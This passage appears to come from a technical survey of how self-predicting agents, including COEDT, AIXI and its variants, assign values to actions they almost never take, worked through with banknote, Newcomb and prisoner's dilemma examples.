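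*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) narrows such bounds by assuming that average outcomes change smoothly with the circumstances. Suppose $10 notes printed in 2010 pay $9 on average, and assume this average changes by at most 50 cents for each year of printing. Notes from 2012 must then pay between $8 and $10 on average, even if nobody has ever taken one. That is enough to choose them over $5, but we can't use the records for 2012 to test the assumed 50-cent limit.

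Pessimism uses the lowest value in the range. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a version that gives every unrecorded action the lowest possible reward. They note that companies tend to avoid actions with poor results, so many unrecorded actions are probably bad. Pessimism is also common in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns to make a series of decisions from a fixed set of records. Many such programs estimate a decision's value partly from the estimated value of the best decision at the next step, so one overestimate can spread to all earlier steps.

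A pessimistic agent values an unrecorded $10 note at $0. This keeps it from choosing the note because of an inflated estimate, but it also means the agent keeps taking the $5 note. Sachdeva and colleagues got better results by limiting how often a policy could take unrecorded acts. They estimate the probability of those acts by subtracting the average weight from 1. For example, if every record is of a $5 choice and a policy takes the $10 note 30% of the time, each record has weight 0.7, which is 0.3 short of 1. The limit controls the risk, but it also prevents the policy from always taking the $10 note, however good it is.

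### The statistician and the self-predicting agent

The statistician and the agent both need a value for an act that their evidence doesn't cover, and both can doubt whether that value makes sense. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions a philosophical difficulty with counterfactual outcomes for people whose propensity score is 0 or 1, which is similar to Levi's view of acts that an agent is certain not to take.

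In Newcomb's problem, a statistician would treat the agent's disposition as a confounder, because it influences both the choice and the contents of the closed box. The adjustment formula therefore compares people who share a disposition but choose differently. If everyone follows their disposition, there are no such people and positivity fails. If some people accidentally choose against their disposition, the formula favors taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does. An evidential theorist would rather not adjust for disposition, and then positivity requires only that some people take one box and others take both. The statistician and the evidential theorist can therefore disagree about whether positivity holds.

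Statisticians can often collect the missing data. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) use existing records for the actions that appear in them and run new trials only for the others. An experimenter who took the $10 note 16 times would know its value to within about 75 cents, which is enough to see that it is better than the $5 note. The agent could run the same trials, but only if something makes it take a note it believes is worse.

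A statistician's beliefs also don't normally affect the records. Someone who wrongly thinks that no patient takes a certain drug doesn't stop patients from taking it, and may discover the mistake in the next batch of records. But an agent's certainty that it will take the $5 note can keep $10 choices out of its records. A company that repeatedly retrains a recommendation system on its own logs is an intermediate case. If the system wrongly gives a film no chance of being popular and stops recommending it, the next log contains no recommendations of that film, though viewers may still find it themselves.

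## Conditional oracles and an evidential agent defined by limits

An agent that always takes the $5 note collects no evidence about the $10 note, but it might still judge the $10 note correctly by considering agents slightly less certain than itself. Jessica Taylor develops this idea in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. Her theory, COEDT, is evidential decision theory with a "conditional oracle", a black box that compares conditional probabilities. The agent never takes an action by accident, but its beliefs about itself must be a limit of beliefs that give every action positive probability.

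### Programs that ask about themselves

A fully Bayesian evidential agent would have to work out every world it might be in and then condition on each act. Taylor points out that each of these worlds contains a running copy of the agent, which has to work out all the worlds again, so the calculation never ends. In problems without other agents or predictors, a causal agent avoids this because it overrides the copy's output and so doesn't need to run it. But when it considers an act it doesn't choose, it has to suppose that a physical law is broken, which could have consequences besides changing the act.

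One way to stop the loop is a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced in *Reflective Oracles*. They wanted a game theory in which players are an ordinary part of the environment, like rocks or clouds. The oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. As *Reflective oracles and superationality* defines it, for a program A that always returns 0 or 1 and any number p:

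If P(A returns 1) > p, the oracle answers 1.

If P(A returns 1) < p, the oracle answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This lets it handle programs that contradict its answers. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the oracle answers 1 and returns 1 if it answers 0. Neither definite answer can be right. But if the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so either answer is allowed.

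*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) describes such an oracle as selecting a fixed point known to all the players, where a fixed point is a set of beliefs about one another that stay correct when everyone acts on them. An evidential agent could use such an oracle to predict itself, but there may be several fixed points. Taylor notes that the agent could always take the $10 note and believe that taking the $5 note would go badly, or the reverse. Filling in an arbitrary value allowed the same two self-confirming predictions.

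### Comparing two conditional probabilities

A conditional oracle takes four programs, M, N, M′ and N′. It answers whether the probability that M returns 1, given that N returns 1, is greater than the probability that M′ returns 1, given that N′ returns 1. To use it, we describe the agent's situation as a program W that includes the agent and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

In the simple version of the problem, both notes are certain to pay their face value, so let W return 1 if the agent takes the $10 note and 0 if it takes the $5 note. The agent asks whether W is more likely to return 1 given that it takes the $10 note than given that it takes the $5 note. It takes the $10 note if the answer is 1 and the $5 note if the answer is 0.

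We can check the answer without dividing, by comparing these two products:

Left: P(W returns 1 and takes $10) × P(takes $5)

Right: P(W returns 1 and takes $5) × P(takes $10)

If the left product is larger, the correct answer is 1, and if the right is larger, it is 0. If the products are equal, any answer counts as correct. Comparing products avoids division, but when one act has probability zero, both products are zero, so the oracle can still give any answer.

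Taylor closes the gap by putting a probability distribution over oracles. Every program consults the same oracle, drawn at random from this distribution. There are finitely many programs, and therefore finitely many possible oracles. A distribution is *fully mixed* if it gives each oracle positive probability. Some oracles answer 1 to the agent's question and others answer 0, so under a fully mixed distribution both acts have positive probability.

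Let Q and R be distributions over oracles. Taylor's definition has three steps:

1. Q "weakly leads to" R if oracles from R answer correctly about programs that use oracles from Q. Where the products are equal, R may answer anything.
2. Q leads to R if there are fully mixed distributions Q1, Q2, … approaching Q, and distributions R1, R2, … approaching R, such that each Qn weakly leads to Rn. Q also leads to any weighted average of distributions that it leads to in this way.
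3. Q is *reflective* if it leads to itself.

COEDT uses only reflective distributions. If we required only that Q weakly lead to itself, an agent could still be certain of taking the $5 note, because any answer about the $10 note would then be correct.

### Why the agent takes the $10 note

Suppose the agent takes the $10 note with probability x. Since W returns 1 exactly when it does, the left product is x(1 − x) and the right product is 0:

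| Probability of taking the $10 note | Left | Right | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | about 0.000001 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |

Any reflective distribution Q is a weighted average of limits of distributions Rn, where each Rn answers correctly about some fully mixed Qn. Under every Qn, x is strictly between 0 and 1, so the correct answer is 1, and each Rn gives that answer with probability 1. The same is true of the limits and of their average Q, so the agent takes the $10 note.

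The argument rules out an agent that is certain of taking the $5 note. However close a fully mixed distribution is to that agent's beliefs, a correct oracle for that distribution recommends the $10 note with certainty, so the recommendations can't approach a distribution that recommends the $5 note. Taylor calls the bad equilibrium "extremely unstable", because the conditional values become correct as soon as the $10 note has any probability. Her idea resembles perfect equilibrium in this respect.

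The method also works when the $10 note may be forged. Taylor represents intermediate utilities by letting W randomise, so W can return 1 with probability 0.9 if the agent takes the $10 note and 0.5 if it takes the $5 note. These are the exact conditional probabilities at every fully mixed stage, and they correspond to $9 and $5.

Arbitrary trembles allowed any value from $0 to $10, but these don't, because they change only the oracle's answers. W determines whether the note is genuine by its own random draw, which is independent of the oracle, so the tremble is exogenous. The answer therefore depends on how we write W. To model the dealer who swaps in a forgery, we would write W to return 0 whenever the agent takes the $10 note, and the agent would take the $5 note.

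### Why a reflective distribution exists

Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that at least one reflective distribution exists for any finite set of programs that always halt, so this result is not vacuous.

The theorem concerns a rule that assigns to each point of a region a set of points in that region. The region must be closed, bounded and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points). Each assigned set must be nonempty and convex, and the rule must have a closed graph, meaning that if pairs of a point and a member of its set approach a limit, the limit is also such a pair. Under these conditions, some point belongs to its own assigned set.

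Here each point is a distribution over oracles, and the rule assigns to Q all the distributions that Q leads to. Taylor checks the conditions as follows:

- *Nonempty.* Mix Q with a small share of some fully mixed distribution. The mixture is fully mixed, and at least one distribution answers correctly about it, because we can settle the answer to each question separately. As the share shrinks to zero, some subsequence of these correct distributions has a limit, and Q leads to that limit.
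- *Convex.* The definition includes all weighted averages. Taylor added them for this purpose and doesn't know whether the proof needs them.
- *Closed graph.* The definition already includes the limits, and Taylor shows that taking averages doesn't disturb this.

Some distribution therefore leads to itself. Taylor also proves that leading to a distribution implies weakly leading to it, so a reflective distribution still answers correctly whenever both conditions have positive probability.

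The theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one reflective distribution or that all of them are good. Taylor leaves open whether the result extends to infinitely many programs and what general guarantee COEDT offers a single agent.

### A threat with probability zero

A conditional oracle has only two possible answers, so Taylor splits a choice among three acts between two sub-agents. The first can take one act or pass control to the second, which chooses between the other two. She initially thought fully mixed distributions would make this safe, and gave a proof for a version with $5, $10 and $15 notes. She later added a correction because the method can fail.

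In her counterexample, the first sub-agent can take a payoff of 0 or pass, and the second chooses between 1/2 and 1. Both want the same payoff to be as high as possible, so the first should pass and the second should choose 1. But there is also an equilibrium in which the first passes and the second chooses 1/2. These probabilities show one fully mixed stage that supports it:

| First sub-agent | Second sub-agent would choose | Probability | Payoff |
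|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 1/2 | 0.9898 | 1/2 |
| Passes | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Takes 0 | 1/2 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Takes 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

Given that the second sub-agent chooses 1, the first has usually taken 0. The second sub-agent's options are worth

Choose 1: 0.0001 × 1 / 0.0101 ≈ 0.01

Choose 1/2: 0.9898 × 0.5 / 0.9899 ≈ 0.5

The second sub-agent therefore chooses 1/2. Passing is worth about 0.5 to the first sub-agent and taking 0 is worth nothing, so it passes. If we replace 0.01 with ε and 0.0001 with ε², the same comparisons hold for every small ε. In the limit, the first sub-agent passes and the second chooses 1/2, both with certainty. They get only half the payoff they could have had, because of a threat that the first sub-agent never carries out and would gain nothing by carrying out.

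The threat works because the two slips are correlated. If the first sub-agent's slips were independent of the second's choice, choosing 1 would be worth twice as much as choosing 1/2. Selten's trembles are independent, but sub-agents that consult the same oracle can slip together.

The order of the options also matters. If the first sub-agent could take the payoff of 1 or pass, it would always take the payoff, since passing could yield at most 1/2. But we can't arrange the options from best to worst without already knowing their values.

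Taylor suggests letting the oracle return more than two answers. One query could then compare all three acts, whose conditional values would be 0, 1/2 and 1 at every fully mixed stage. This fixes the problem for a single choice, but she considers it serious whenever an agent makes several decisions in sequence or several agents share a goal.

Correlated slips also affect games between agents with different goals. In the prisoner's dilemma, either mutual silence or mutual informing can be reflective. If two COEDT agents both intend to stay silent and their slips nearly always coincide, neither expects to gain by informing. If both intend to inform and their slips are independent, neither expects to gain by staying silent.

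A comment under *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* compares the problem to the folk theorems for repeated games, in which players can support many outcomes, including very bad ones, by threatening to punish anyone who departs from them. The commenter suspects that a similar theorem holds for COEDT. But when an agent conditions on its own improbable act, the cases include both ones where others are punishing it and ones where it is punishing others, so it may be impossible for every threat to be as severe as possible at once.

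### Limits and infinitesimals

Abram Demski wrote *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* partly in response to COEDT. He at first worried that a construction using limits was too specialised for a basic account of rationality. He changed his mind because such limits amount to hyperreal probabilities, which are closely related to Popper functions. He concludes that any reasonable way to condition on an unchosen act will resemble a limit, even if the resemblance isn't obvious.

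That is a good reason not to dismiss COEDT as a trick, but limits in general can still give the $10 note any value. Demski acknowledges that hyperreal probabilities don't solve decision problems by themselves, because it is far from obvious how an agent should assign them to logical facts such as what its own program returns. He credits Taylor with a particular way of constructing the limit.

He then uses this idea to extend the argument of *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, in which an agent that knows how it will randomise gets the same values from causal and evidential reasoning. The original argument makes four assumptions:

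1. Both theories use the same causal graph, and the agent's probabilities fit it.
2. Every act has at least some minimum probability.
3. The agent knows the probabilities with which it will choose each act.
4. Nothing influences the act directly except the agent's choice of those probabilities.

Demski can drop the minimum probability in the second assumption by defining conditional values as limits. He had defended that minimum by arguing that evidential theory is clearly defined only for acts with positive probability, but a causal theorist could reply that this is a defect of evidential theory. With the limit definition, evidential and causal theory still agree when some acts have probability zero.

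Taylor's theorem also supports the third assumption. Demski hadn't shown that an agent's choice could always be consistent with its knowledge of that choice. If it couldn't, his argument would rest on an impossible premise. He takes the existence of reflective distributions to show that an agent can have this much self-knowledge.

The first assumption prevents us from giving the two theories different problems and then blaming one for doing worse. But a limited agent's causal beliefs may conflict with its other beliefs, and a critic could say that the theories should differ in exactly these cases, which Demski sets aside. A critic could also argue that some decisions have no reasonable causal structure.

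### Other causes of the act

Demski considers the fourth assumption the shakiest. He defends it partly by arguing that if an agent repeatedly tries different acts to see what happens, anything that varies with the act will look like an effect of it. He therefore suggests that things we took for causes of the act should often appear in the graph as effects.

One commenter objects using the example of two distant copies of a deterministic program that have the same information. Anyone uncertain what the copies will do should expect them to do the same thing, but the two acts can't cause each other. Demski replies that he has a logical kind of causation in mind, in which an agent controls what its exact copy does. The commenter answers that mutual control puts a loop in the graph, which causal graphs don't allow, but accepts that this matters less for exact copies, since there is only one logical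 fact about what their program does. But agents that aren't copies can also have correlated acts. This happens in COEDT because each agent knows the distribution over oracles but not which oracle it is consulting.

In Newcomb's problem, whether COEDT agrees with causal decision theory depends on how we draw the causal graph. If the predictor runs the agent's program with the same oracle, it gets the same output. A different answer from the oracle would then change both the prediction and the act, as a change in disposition would, so a COEDT agent takes one box. A causal agent takes both boxes if we draw the oracle as a common cause of the prediction and the act, which violates the fourth assumption. If we instead follow Demski and draw the prediction as an effect of the act, a causal agent also takes one box.

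The two theories can also agree on taking both boxes. If the predictor knows only the probabilities the agent has chosen, the agent knows them too, so the agent's act gives no further evidence about whether the million is in the box. The fourth assumption therefore makes the theories agree but doesn't determine which choice they recommend.

Demski (2018) further argues in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* that an agent's estimates of its actions' outcomes shouldn't be systematically correctable. Suppose an agent chooses heads or tails against an opponent who sees its choice, so it always gets 0. Holding the opponent's response fixed, the other side would have given it 1. A causal agent that reasons this way learns to expect 1/2 from each side. If it could leave the game with 1/4, it would keep playing and get 0 every time, a mistake that using conditional expected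 values would correct.

But this argument applies only to acts that the agent keeps taking. As Demski acknowledges, nobody can show that beliefs are wrong if they are all conditional on something that never happens. In the blackmail problem, an agent that always refuses and one that always pays can both correctly predict what follows from their own choice. COEDT could supply the missing conditional values, but Demski sees no argument that a causal agent's estimates must match them.

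### Defined values for badly behaved agents

Demski thinks of a COEDT agent as learning from an infinite sequence of imaginary agents that explore less and less, none of which is a COEDT agent. He suspects that someone could exploit this difference to make COEDT behave badly, but he doesn't construct an example.

A comment under his article raises the concern that although COEDT ensures that the value conditional on each act exists, it doesn't ensure that the agent behaves sensibly in the cases used to calculate it. Those cases are very rare, and the definition allows any behaviour that is rare enough. A comment under *Dutch-Booking CDT* raises a similar concern, the cosmic-ray problem.

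The banknotes can show how this defeats COEDT. Suppose that an agent that takes the $10 note must then decide whether to keep it or burn it. At one fully mixed stage, it takes the $10 note and would burn it with probability 0.01, and takes it and would keep it with probability 0.0001. Taking the $10 note is then worth

10 × 0.0001 / 0.0101 ≈ $0.10

The agent takes the $5 note instead. As in the example with 0, 1/2 and 1, we can choose the other probabilities so that this pattern still holds in the limit, where the agent is certain that it would keep a $10 note if it had one. It avoids the $10 note because of what it would do with that note in cases whose probability goes to zero.

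*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) gives unreliable conditional values less weight. Its agent chooses among models of how its acts affect the outcome. It multiplies the difference between a model's estimates and the conditional values by the probability of using that model, and rejects the model if the result is too large. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of using a model, a $6 difference counts as $0.000006. This stops a worthless conditional value from disqualifying a good model, but it also lets through a bad model that the agent never uses.

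Demski sees COEDT's main achievement as separating problems that require experiments from simple choices that don't. In the scary door problem, doors of a certain red colour may hide monsters that would destroy the universe if disturbed, and the only way to find out is to open one. An agent that experiments with everything will eventually open such a door, while one that refuses may never learn that the doors are safe. COEDT can't remove this dilemma, but it shows that an agent can refuse to open the doors and still reliably take the $10 note.

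### When an agent can tell whether it has randomised

An agent could avoid imaginary stages by actually randomising, but an act can again have probability zero if the agent learns that its randomiser is off. A writer who posts as Nisan designed a test environment to isolate this problem. The agent only reports an estimate of what each act would bring, and the environment chooses the act. With probability 1 − ε, the environment takes the act with the highest estimate. Otherwise it picks one at random.

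Before reporting, the agent receives an observation and an accurate prior distribution that covers its own behaviour. The observation may contain useful information about the world, and it also reveals whether the environment will pick at random.

Suppose ε is 0.02 and the observation reveals whether the $10 note is genuine. An agent that ignores the observation and conditions only on its prior values the notes at $9 and $5. These values are well defined because random picks give each note a probability of at least 0.01. The agent receives the $10 note 99% of the time and earns 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 5 = $8.96 on average, but it takes forgeries that it could have recognised from the observation.

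If the agent conditions on everything it observed, it can do no better than before. Once it learns that the note is forged and the randomiser is off, its act depends only on its own estimates. If its prior implies that it will take the $10 note in this case, taking the $5 note has probability zero, and the value of taking it is 0/0. The randomiser no longer gives every act positive probability, because the agent has learned that it is off.

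Nisan later proposed an agent that keeps what it has learned about the note but forgets whether the randomiser is on, and only then conditions on each act. If the note is genuine, it gets values of $10 and $5, and if the note is forged, it gets $0 and $5. It therefore takes the $5 note only when the other is forged, and its overall average rises to

0.98 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5) + 0.01 × 9 + 0.01 × 5 = $9.45

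This works because the randomiser is independent of the note. The agent still has to know which observations describe the same note when the randomiser is on and when it is off. Nisan's agent doesn't know this at the start, so it considers every way of matching them and uses the one with the highest expected reward under its prior. Nisan proves that it then does as well as any agent could in this family of problems.

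The family excludes cases in which the randomiser affects the payoff other than through the act. One such case is Troll Bridge, a problem in which an agent is penalised for exploring. Suppose the bridge collapses whenever the randomiser sends the agent across, but would hold if the agent chose to cross. Every randomised crossing would end badly, and Nisan expects that a version of the agent extended to this problem would avoid crossing.

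## Universal Bayesian agents that predict their own actions

Unlike Taylor's and Nisan's agents, which start with an accurate description of their situation, a universal agent starts with almost no knowledge of its world and learns from experience. If it also predicts its own actions, it may become almost certain which ones it will take, and it then needs sensible values for the actions it almost certainly won't take.

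### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI sends its environment an action and gets back a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and gives simpler ones more weight. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for environment ν, AIXI predicts

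P(percepts if actions) = sum over environments ν of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(percepts if actions)

Every environment AIXI considers takes the agent's actions as inputs, so AIXI doesn't need probabilities for its own actions and can't divide by zero when one of them is certain not to happen. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who affects the game only by pressing buttons, and says that Levi's slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction", holds for AIXI.

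The drawback is that AIXI can't learn that its own behaviour is unreliable. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot that reasoned like AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

AIXI can also be wrong about acts it doesn't take. Suppose it gives weight 0.4 to an honest dealer and 0.6 to one who always swaps in a forgery. On a single morning, the $10 note has an expected value of 0.4 × $9 = $3.60, so the $5 note looks better. But AIXI plans ahead. If the dealer is honest, it could earn an extra $4 on average every later morning by taking the $10 note, so with enough mornings left it will try that note to find out.

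AIXI won't try the other note if it believes that the dishonest dealer would also refuse to serve it ever again. Trying the note would then change its average payoff on each later morning by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 5 = −$1.40. AIXI therefore keeps taking the $5 note, and its experience fits both dealers equally well.

### Conditioning on an act or on a whole policy

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) consider agents that are part of their environment and make a series of choices. A hidden state can influence both what the agent does and what it experiences, as the brain lesion does in Murder Lesion. The agent's model therefore includes probabilities for its own actions.

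An action-evidential agent treats only its next act as evidence about its next percept, while a policy-evidential agent also uses all the acts it plans to take later. Suppose a predictor fills a box today based on its prediction of what the agent will choose tomorrow, and the agent looks inside today. Only the policy-evidential agent treats tomorrow's planned choice as evidence about what it will see.

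Both agents need an "action-positive" model, which gives every act positive probability in every hidden state, after any history possible in that state. Everitt and colleagues impose this requirement because an agent can't condition on an act that has zero probability. They accept that the model will then be inaccurate, since the agent's actual policy is deterministic.

An agent that conditions on an infinite policy may be conditioning on a zero-probability event, even if every single act has positive probability. Suppose an agent expects to take the $5 note with probability 0.99 each morning, independently of other mornings. The probability that it takes the note every morning is about 37% over 100 mornings (0.99^100) and about 0.004% over 1,000. Over infinitely many mornings, even the policy the agent expects to follow most closely has probability zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this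 by giving the agent a finite lifetime.

### One mixture for actions and percepts

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a more direct change to AIXI. Its agent, joint AIXI, uses a universal mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Each hypothesis now describes a universe that contains the agent.

This mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, because one of its hypotheses treats every action and percept as a series of fair coin tosses. If that hypothesis has weight w, any history that takes n bits to write down has probability at least w/2^n. Every act therefore has a conditional value, even if the agent reads its own source code. Wyeth makes this point about a related agent, but says it is still an open problem what happens as learning pushes some acts' probabilities close to zero.

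A small mixture shows what can go wrong. Suppose an agent chooses between the two notes every morning, cares only about that morning's payoff, and has four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Chance of taking the $10 note each morning | Average payoff from taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always takes the $5 note | 0.97 | 0 | Undefined |
| Agent acts at random, dealer is honest | 0.01 | 1/2 | $9 |
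| Agent acts at random, dealer swaps the note | 0.01 | 1/2 | $0 |
| Agent takes the $10 note only when a cosmic ray strikes | 0.01 | 1/1,000 | $3 after a reset |

When the agent supposes that it takes the $10 note, it multiplies each hypothesis's current weight by the probability which that hypothesis gives to the act, then rescales. This makes its reasoning evidential. The $10 note starts out worth slightly less than $4.50, so the agent takes the $5 note, and each morning's choice then changes the weights:

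| Mornings so far | Probability of taking the $10 note next | Value given that it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | $4.50 |
| 5 | 0.033% | $4.45 |
| 10 | 0.0020% | $3.74 |
| 20 | 0.0010% | $3.00 |

Each time the agent takes the $5, the hypotheses on which it acts at random lose half their weight relative to the first hypothesis, while the cosmic-ray hypothesis loses almost none. So as the agent learns its habits, the value it assigns to the $10 note comes to depend almost entirely on what happens to damaged agents. If the first hypothesis is true, the agent predicts what it will do and receive more and more accurately, but the value it assigns to the $10 note still comes only from false hypotheses, because the true one contributes nothing to it.

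If a Bayesian mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, the usual convergence theorem says that its predictions converge to the truth with probability 1, but only along histories that the true universe can produce. If the agent never takes the $10 note, none of those histories include taking it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent correctly predicts what would happen if it did.

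For joint AIXI, even this limited guarantee can fail, because none of the hypotheses in its mixture can describe AIXI-like planning, which is too hard to compute. Wyeth and Hutter use an environment that returns the agent's choice, 0 or 1, as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequences of choices, joint AIXI's mixture never settles on predicting that the reward will match the choice. AIXI's own mixture does learn this, because its hypothesis that the reward equals the choice predicts correctly whatever the choices are.

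The failure depends partly on the probabilities of the possible next symbols adding up to less than 1, which can happen because some programs stop producing output. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the mixture learns every deterministic environment in its class, even if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments involving chance, such as one where a tenth of the $10 notes are forged. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences that cause the failure.

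Another mixture splits each universe into an agent and an environment and updates the weights only on percepts, so the agent's choices no longer count as evidence about which universe it is in. But the split requires each universe to specify what would happen after every possible action, and "the agent always takes the $5 note" doesn't include what would happen if the agent took the $10 note.

### Self-AIXI

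*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which uses one mixture over environments, which take actions as inputs, and a separate mixture over policies that the agent might be following. Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead, whereas AIXI searches through all its possible plans. It estimates each action's value by assuming that it will afterwards behave as its policy mixture predicts, then takes the action with the highest value. The policy mixture learns from these choices, so its predictions should gradually include the improvements that the agent makes at each step.

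Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. They assume that its policy mixture includes its actual policy, which reflective oracles can ensure. They also need an assumption about actions the agent doesn't take.

Let D be the agent's shortfall after a history, meaning the highest expected reward it could still get minus the expected reward from the policy being evaluated. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. A policy is "sensible off-policy" if, from some time on,

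E[maximum over acts a of the expected D after a] ≤ (1 + α) × E[D after the act taken]

for some α with 1 + α < 1/γ. The averages E are over histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. If γ is 0.9, the shortfall after the worst act can be at most about 11% larger than the shortfall after the act taken. If γ is 0.99, the limit is about 1%, so the condition is stricter for more patient agents.

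The condition lets the proof extend a one-step comparison to the whole future. Suppose choosing the best next act would improve on the policy by less than β on average. The shortfall now is then less than β plus γ times the later shortfall after the worst act. The condition replaces that later shortfall with at most 1 + α times the one after acts actually taken, which gives

shortfall < β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

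As the agent gets better at predicting itself, β approaches zero and so does the shortfall. But this holds only if the agent's predictions about itself aren't much worse after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies this condition except in some exotic cases. Wyeth, who calls this condition "reasonable off-policy", objects that the condition is inscrutable and essentially assumes the conclusion.

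### Sink or swim

Wyeth credits a writer called Diffractor with a case that violates the condition. An agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer. It could stay where it is, or jump into the water and then either swim across or sink and drown. Jumping in and swimming is clearly best, but the agent isn't certain that it would swim.

Suppose that staying is worth 5, reaching the other island is worth 10 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent predicts that it would swim with probability s after jumping, the values are

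Jump: s × 10 + (1 − s) × 0 = 10s

Stay: 5

With s = 0.3, jumping is worth 3, so the agent stays. If it were in the water, it would swim, because it would then be choosing between 10 and 0, but it can't learn this by staying. If it faces a similar choice every morning, it can keep correctly predicting that it will stay while wrongly expecting that it would sink if it jumped.

For a single morning, the agent's remaining shortfall is 0 after staying, and it predicts a shortfall of 10 − 3 = 7 after jumping. The condition fails because it allows the second figure to be only slightly larger than the first. It also fails if the choice comes up every morning.

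AIXI avoids this mistake by planning both steps at once and assuming that it will carry out its plan. But planning this way also sends the robot back into the radioactive room. Wyeth sees a trade-off between an agent trusting itself to follow a plan and being able to learn that something might interfere.

Self-AIXI can also run into a zero denominator. Its environment mixture doesn't need the probability of jumping, but to predict what it would do in the water, the agent has to update its policy mixture on having jumped. If every policy in that mixture assigns jumping zero probability, the update gives 0/0. Wyeth notes that Catt and colleagues are inconsistent about whether to make this update when comparing acts, though they seem to intend it.

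### A broken theorem about self-trust

Wyeth's own agent, self-reflective AIXI, also looks one step ahead but uses a single mixture for actions and percepts. Reflective oracles allow the agent's hypotheses to represent its own behaviour. Wyeth argues that the choice between one mixture and two matters little in this setting, because each gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it.

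Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy condition with a simpler assumption of self-trust. He stated a theorem that the agent will behave nearly optimally if it gives probability at least 1 − δ to following its own decision rule in the true, deterministic environment, and δ is small enough.

He has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof assumes that the agent will value each later step at least about as highly as the best act available there. But the agent's estimates for acts it wouldn't take can be too low, so this assumption isn't justified. He suggests that a special kind of reflective oracle might repair the result, but doesn't think the theorem is true as stated.

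Sink or swim shows how self-trust can fail to help. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.999 to the true universe, in which it always stays, and 0.001 to one in which it jumps on 1% of mornings and sinks. Then

P(sinks | jumps) = (0.001 × 0.01) / (0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.01) = 1

The agent therefore values jumping at 0. Making the second weight smaller doesn't change this, because the true universe assigns probability zero to jumping, so the value conditional on jumping comes entirely from the second hypothesis.

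### Embedded equilibria

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google, 2025) develops a similar theory for several agents that predict one another. Each agent has a mixture over universes that include itself, and updates this mixture on both its actions and its percepts. Some agents plan their whole future, while others plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that.

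Every act's value is well defined if the mixture has a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that it gives positive probability to every finite history. Including one universe in which everything is random guarantees this. The agent's predictions converge to the truth with probability 1 if the mixture has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives every history at least some fixed fraction of its true probability. This convergence again holds only along histories that can occur.

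They prove that agents meeting these requirements in repeated games come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its acts are connected with other agents', and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. The idea combines Spohn's dependency equilibria, which allow players' acts to be correlated, with Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's subjective equilibria, in which players can be wrong about what never happens.

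In the prisoner's dilemma, correlated beliefs can support cooperation. Suppose an agent thinks that it and its opponent may run similar programs:

| | Opponent stays silent | Opponent informs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays silent | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent informs | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With the payoffs used earlier, staying silent has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and informing has one of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If all four probabilities were 0.25, the values would be 1 for staying silent and 2 for informing. Meulemans and colleagues justify correlated beliefs by simplicity, since a universe where two agents share code takes fewer bits to describe than one where they have separate programs.

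After many rounds in which both stay silent, the agent may be nearly certain that this will continue. The payoff it expects from informing then depends on why it thinks it might inform. Both programs might switch to informing in the same round, or its own program might inform by mistake. As with Halpern and Pass's translucent players, staying silent remains best only if the agent assigns probability at least one half to the opponent informing, given that the agent itself informs. Rounds in which both stay silent give no direct evidence about this probability.

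False beliefs matter less in some settings. Kalai and Lehrer showed that when agents treat their own policies as separate from the environment, every subjective equilibrium of a repeated game leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium. The result requires players to see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. An agent that knew the average payoff of the $10 note would take it.

The result fails when agents also have to learn their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent might believe any change from its current policy would be catastrophic, and so never gather the evidence that would correct this belief.

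### Simplicity and exploration

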